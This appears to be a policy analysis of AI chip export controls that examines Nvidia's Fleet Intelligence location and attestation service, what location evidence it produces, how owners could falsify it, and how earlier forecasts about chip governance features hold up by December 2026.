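A governance feature can also increase sales. The Atlantic Council article describes "trusted trade", in which officials who can check where chips are could allow more exports to countries with a smuggling problem. The CAIS Action Fund argues that without such checks, a government must choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers towards Chinese technology, and widespread smuggling.

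A sale needs permission from both sides, so its probability is the chance that the exporting government allows it times the chance that the buyer's side accepts the chip. A governance feature may raise the first and lower the second. The following numbers are invented:

| Market | Without the feature | With the feature | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted: $4 billion a year | 20% × 90% = 18% | 70% × 60% = 42% | +24 points |
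| Open: $10 billion a year | 100% × 95% = 95% | 100% × 90% = 90% | −5 points |

With the middle assumptions for margin and replacement, the company gains $720 million in the restricted market over two years and loses $375 million in the open market. Its net gain is $345 million, or about $170 per chip over 2 million chips. If the exporting government's approval rate for the restricted market rose only to 40%, the chance of a sale there would be 24%, the gain there would fall to $180 million, and the company would lose $195 million overall. The result depends mostly on how firmly that government commits to better access.

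An estimate of a governance feature's effect on revenue should count only the sales a company could not replace, both in markets the feature closes and in markets it opens. A designer with more orders than chips loses little when one country refuses its chips, but it also gains little when another country opens, because it could have sold those chips elsewhere. Adjusting only the losses for replacement sales would make governance features look more profitable than they are.

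Location checks would also not open every restricted market. The sales that Jefferies expected Nvidia to lose under the November rules involve overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Those chips may be where the seller sent them, and the concern is who uses them. The Atlantic Council article acknowledges that location alone cannot show this and recommends adding checks on ownership and on access to cloud services. An estimate that counts those sales as a benefit should therefore include the cost of these customer checks as well as the cost of the chip feature.

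## Nvidia's location software compared with earlier forecasts

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that reports which GPUs a data centre has, what condition they are in and where they are, can be compared with earlier forecasts. Nvidia announced it about 23 months after CNAS published its report on secure chips, and began requiring some customers to use it about 35 months after the report. But Nvidia's documentation describes no delay-based location check, the software that forecasters expected soonest.

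### From private demonstrations to a sales condition

- 2025: Nvidia demonstrates location software privately for several months, according to Reuters.
- December 2025: Reuters reports on the software, and Nvidia announces an optional service that customers install themselves.
- 3 March 2026: Nvidia (2026) publishes version 0.3.4 of the agent, the program that runs on customers' servers, under an open-source licence.
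- 11 May 2026: Nvidia (2026) announces the general release of the service as Fleet Intelligence.
- By early November 2026: Bloomberg reports that cloud providers in Southeast Asia must enrol if they want to become official Nvidia partners.
- 30 November 2026: Nvidia says it will require some cloud providers outside the US to use the service, which covers more than 100,000 GPUs.
- 3 December 2026: Huang tells the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia has "developed and deployed" location technology.

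In December 2025, Nvidia described its software as opt-in and read-only, and said its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. A spokesperson said the software would monitor "fleet health, integrity, and inventory", without mentioning location, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*. The article also cites Reuters, which reported that the software times messages between customers' machines and Nvidia's servers, and would locate a GPU about as precisely as ordinary internet geolocation services do.

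Nvidia first required enrolment from new applicants for official cloud partner status in Southeast Asia, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Partners get a public endorsement and preferred access to Nvidia's chips. Nvidia had not clarified whether existing partners must enrol too. The 30 November requirement covers some "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in AI computing. CBS News reported that Nvidia wants to verify their chips and locations for Commerce Department audits and will also check customers' sites after delivery. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the rules or what the penalties will be.

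### What the service checks

A customer installs the agent on each server, and the agent sends readings on power, temperature, errors and software versions to Nvidia's cloud service. It cannot change the server's settings, and customers can read its source code to see what it collects. The service also uses remote attestation to check the firmware of newer GPUs. Nvidia's attestation service compares each GPU's signed measurements with the values Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware, and reports pass or fail.

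Fleet Intelligence's attestation checks run daily or on demand. Nvidia's release post limits them to the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The service can also monitor Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200, and a later version added the older A100, but none of these provides signed evidence through Fleet Intelligence. This seems to be a product choice, since the H100 supports attestation and Intel's service already checks it.

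This gap matters for smuggling. Tom's Hardware reported that the non-profit C4ADS traced $13.4 million of Nvidia GPUs through Southeast Asian trade routes between 2022 and 2025, and all of the models it listed are older than Blackwell. For such chips, Nvidia records whatever serial number the agent reports. Because owners control the server and have the agent's source code, a skilled owner could alter the agent to keep listing chips that had left the building.

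### What location evidence the service produces

Nvidia's *Get inventory report* lists the information customers can download about each server, and its *Get detailed node information* gives nearly the same location and attestation fields for a single machine. The evidence comes from several sources, some easier for an owner to falsify than others.

| Information | Source | What it can establish |
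|---|---|---|
| Compute zone, usually a region or data centre | An optional label the operator gives when enrolling the agent | What the operator claims |
| Coordinates of the zone | Users can edit them in the service | What the user claims |
| City, country and coordinates of the server | Nvidia does not state how it obtains them | Unclear |
| Public IP address | Apparently the server's internet connection | Where its traffic enters the internet |
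| GPU serial numbers | The agent | Which chips the agent reports |
| Signed firmware check, on Blackwell and newer | The GPU's own key | Which chip replied, but not where it was |

Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* for version 1.1 had users assign machines to zones by hand. Since version 1.4.2, the agent has passed on the zone label, and a machine without one appears as "Unassigned", according to Nvidia's *Inventory*. The change makes the records more consistent but no harder to falsify, because the operator still chooses the label. Nvidia's *Grouping and Tagging* says customers can use the groups as they see fit.

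None of these records includes a round-trip time or a distance from a known server. The attestation record gives the time Nvidia's service issued its result, but only in whole seconds. A one-second round trip would allow a distance of 100,000 km, five times the greatest distance between two points on Earth. The release notes for versions 1.1 to 1.9 in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* mention a measure of network delay, but Nvidia added it to troubleshoot the flow of data from agents.

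Reuters may still be right about the timing method. Nvidia's servers could time messages without showing customers the result, or Nvidia may have dropped the method before the general release. The location in the record could also come from the server's IP address, which would be about as precise as Reuters described. An outsider could test this cheaply by enrolling a server in a known place, sending its traffic through another country and checking which location the report gave.

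A company in Johor, Malaysia, could move 1,000 B200s to Shanghai, keep the "Johor" label and send the agents' traffic through a proxy, an intermediate computer, in Malaysia. Nvidia's *Usage* covers proxy settings as ordinary troubleshooting, because many data centres need them. The GPUs would still pass their firmware checks, since nobody had altered the firmware, and the IP address would probably look Malaysian. A check from Singapore that measured reply times would be much harder to fool. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a reply would take at least 38 ms, compared with a few milliseconds from Johor.

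Customers can also download reports with Nvidia's digital signature. The signature shows that a report came from Nvidia's service and has not been changed since, but it does not confirm the location that the operator entered. If an operator unenrols a machine, the agent stops reporting, but the machine still appears in the service's inventory reports, so an inspector could ask where it went. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software, so somebody may have to ask for the records first.

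The service is therefore more useful as an inventory for inspectors than as independent proof of location. An inspector at a data centre with Blackwell chips could request a new integrity check and compare the signed results with the list of delivered chips. This use fits the purpose Nvidia gave in November and is probably one of the simpler ways to comply with the Chip Security Act.

Adding a delay-based check should take less work than starting from scratch, because Fleet Intelligence already obtains signed replies to fresh random numbers from newer GPUs. Nvidia would still have to time these replies from landmarks near the permitted sites and measure signing times and error rates. If a GPU took 50 ms to produce its evidence, that alone would add 5,000 km to the distance limit, so the work might include developing a faster form of reply.

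### Scoring the forecasts

Most of the forecasts were conditional on somebody doing the work. A forecast that leading firms could finish a feature in two years is wrong only if they tried and took longer. If nobody tried, the forecast cannot be scored, although anyone who used it to predict a calendar date would still have been wrong.

| Forecast | Condition | Position in December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
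| CNAS, January 2024: chips already have many of the necessary features | None | Fleet Intelligence reuses Nvidia's existing attestation tools | Right for basic software |
| IAPS, 2024: delay-based software in six months at best, for under $1 million | Someone builds it | A rudimentary outside prototype exists, but Nvidia documents no such check | Plausible, but untested at scale |
| Petrie, April 2024: licensing firmware deployed in 12 months at best | The chip designer writes and signs it | No sign that a designer has begun | No result |
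| FlexHEG memo, August 2024: compelling prototypes by the end of 2025 | A consolidated research effort | Only early prototypes of parts | Date missed, condition unmet |
| Nvidia, 2025, as former congressional staffers recall: tracking needs entirely new technology and would be easy to fool | None | Software built from existing parts, with location records an owner could falsify | First claim wrong, second largely right |
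| Avellar and Grunewald, 2026: delay-based checks in about a year | Companies and regulators act | Congress has not yet passed the requirement | Too early |
| CNAS, January 2024: adequate hardware security in 18 months to 4 years | Involved effort by leading firms | No announced tamper-evident accelerator | Open |

The software forecasts did best, but the evidence for them is weaker than the dates suggest because Nvidia has not said when it started work. If it began in May 2025, when Senator Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, it took about seven months to announce the software and a year to release it generally. That would be close to the IAPS best case for finishing the software. If it began soon after the CNAS report, the same work took up to 28 months, which would fit CNAS's view that years were more likely than months.

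Nvidia could reuse a lot of existing software, which also gives some support to the short estimates. It built the agent on GPUd, an open-source monitoring program, and on its own tools for managing and attesting GPUs.

IAPS's cost estimate remains untested. Nvidia offers the service free to data-centre owners and has not published what it cost to build. The release notes include internal ticket numbers above 3,000, so the whole service probably took far more than the four person-years that $1 million would buy. Nearly all the listed changes concern alerts, charts and error reports, which IAPS's estimate did not cover. The location part may well have cost less than $1 million, but its share of the total cannot be worked out from public information.

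Petrie's estimate for offline licensing is still as uncertain as it was in 2024. Nvidia's denial of kill switches suggests that it does not want customers to associate its software with licensing. There is no sign that the designer Petrie was counting on ever started, so it would be misleading to say that his 12-month estimate has grown to 32 months. The flexHEG memo deserves a lower score because it gave a calendar date for a project whose funding was uncertain.

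### Why the tamper-evidence forecast is still open

If the CNAS range of 18 months to four years began at publication, it ends in January 2028, 13 months from now. The favourable 18-month case passed in July 2025 without an announcement of a tamper-evident accelerator, but the range could still prove correct.

CNAS also assumed that the leading chip firms would make an involved technical effort, and the public evidence suggests that Nvidia has not done so on tamper evidence. Its new link encryption protects customers' data against people who tap the connections. Fleet Intelligence detects altered firmware, which is one kind of tampering, but it does not detect whether somebody has opened a chip's package or read out its key. The measures CBS News listed on 30 November were sales limits, the tracking tool, site checks, remote-access rules and new compliance staff. Nvidia would probably have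 mentioned a tamper-evident product then if it had one close to release.

A secret project is possible, because chip companies rarely discuss unfinished designs. Suppose there was a 30% chance that a leading firm began serious work in January 2024, and that it was equally likely to finish at any time in the CNAS range. After 35 months, the chance that it would have finished is:

(35 − 18) ÷ (48 − 18) ≈ 0.57

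If a firm that finished would also announce the result, the silence makes it less likely that a firm started:

(0.3 × 0.43) ÷ (0.3 × 0.43 + 0.7) ≈ 0.16

The chance that a firm began work in 2024 falls from 30% to about 16%. On these assumptions, the lack of a product is mainly evidence that nobody began, and we can infer little from it about how long the work takes. Someone who started out 90% confident that a firm began in 2024 would have more reason to doubt the CNAS range.

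The range might therefore not be refuted by January 2028 either. If a leading firm starts serious work in January 2027, the result would arrive between July 2028 and January 2031 on CNAS's figures. The forecast is therefore difficult to refute unless someone records when the effort starts. Useful evidence would include a published security specification, a contract or licence condition with milestones, or a report from an independent laboratory that had attacked the hardware.

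### Coverage beside the installed base

The 100,000 GPUs in Fleet Intelligence are a large number for a new service but a small part of what Nvidia has sold. If the world's accelerators reach the equivalent of 60 million H100s by the end of 2026, Nvidia's share of just over 60% would be about 36 million. If the GPUs in Fleet Intelligence were all B200s, each equal to about 2.5 H100s, they would equal 250,000 H100s, or about 0.7% of Nvidia's total. If they were all H100s, they would be about 0.3%.

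The total stock grew from 20 million to 60 million H100-equivalents in a year, which implies that Nvidia sold about 24 million in 2026. That is equivalent to 26,000 B200s a day, so the service covers roughly four days of Nvidia's sales.

A single site can have more GPUs than the software now covers. Solstice, a supercomputer for the US Department of Energy, will have 100,000 Blackwell GPUs, according to Nvidia. A campus that Firmus, an AI cloud company, is building on the Indonesian island of Batam could grow to 170,000 GPUs, according to Zawya's *NVIDIA unlocks AI compute at scale*. Enrolling the Batam campus at that size would more than double present coverage, so it could rise quickly if Nvidia applied its new requirement to the largest overseas sites.

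The software calendar in the previous section projected coverage of 68% of the older computing power about 13 months after a decision to start. Nvidia's actual coverage was below 1% a year after it announced the service. The calendar assumed that Nvidia would install the software on every new machine and that most owners would cooperate, but neither happened while the service was optional. Forecasts that only estimate when the software will work miss this difference of about a factor of 100.

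The enrolled GPUs are also unlikely to be a random sample. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, judged that the service was unlikely to stop smuggling because operators could decline to enrol. Owners who hide chips have the most reason to decline, so if the service covers 1% of chips, it probably covers well under 1% of smuggled ones. Mandatory enrolment helps only if somebody checks that operators enrolled every machine.

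Megaspeed, the Singapore-based customer under investigation, shows what can go wrong with a one-off count. Huang said that Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and counted every GPU. At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren said that the company's chips were reportedly turning up in Shanghai (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Warren was making a case against Nvidia. Both statements could be true, because an owner can move chips after a count. Continuous reporting could have shown that the machines had stopped reporting, provided Megaspeed had enrolled them and someone had checked the reports.

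### Whether engineering, politics or demand set the pace

Engineering explains only part of the 35 months between the CNAS report and the November requirement. If Nvidia built the location software in six months, the best case IAPS gave, and took another five to go from announcement to general release, the two periods total 11 months. In the remaining 24, Nvidia either had not started or had working software that customers could ignore. Engineering could have taken longer, but the private demonstrations show that basic software existed before the public announcement.

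Nvidia probably built a full monitoring service because customers wanted one. It uses the name GPU Health for what appears to be an earlier version, and that name suits a maintenance tool better than an export control. The cloud companies Lambda and IREN tried Fleet Intelligence before its release, and Lambda's chief scientist praised its alerts and fleet health reports, which help operators avoid downtime. Nvidia could therefore develop and offer the tool without asking customers to accept a restriction, and the inventory was part of a product they already wanted.

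The timing suggests that Nvidia made the service compulsory for some operators because of political pressure. It announced the November requirement three days before Huang testified about smuggling, and it set the earlier condition for Southeast Asian partners while Megaspeed was already under investigation. Demand does not explain the change, since operators who valued the monitoring could already get it for free.

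Politics also delayed mandatory use of the service. Warren said at the hearing that Huang had lobbied against chip provisions in the previous year's defence bill and had won another year without new restrictions. Her description is partisan, but it fits the bill's slow progress. If Nvidia had faced a firm legal deadline in 2025, it might have made the service mandatory much sooner and had to offer better location evidence. Without pressure from Congress, it might still have released the monitoring tool, but it would have had little reason to require it overseas.

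### What one case can show

Fleet Intelligence shows that a leading designer can turn existing attestation and monitoring tools into a service for a large fleet within a couple of years, and perhaps within one. It is much weaker evidence about features that customers do not want, because both it and confidential computing, Nvidia's other large security project, had willing buyers. An offline licence gives the owner nothing except permission to use a chip, so Nvidia would probably need more outside pressure to build it and more time to persuade customers to install it.

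The case is also weak evidence about other designers. AMD would have to start from its own attestation tools and spread the cost over a smaller fleet. An estimate for all accelerators should allow extra time for companies that have not built a comparable monitoring service, even if the location check is simple.

One success does not show that a forecaster is generally reliable. Suppose one forecaster had given an 80% chance that location software would be on sale by the end of 2026, and another had given 50%. The release would raise the odds in favour of the first by a factor of only 1.6. The published forecasts gave ranges without probabilities, so they do not allow even this comparison. A single company's decision also affected several of the outcomes, so scoring six or seven forecasts does not provide six or seven independent tests.
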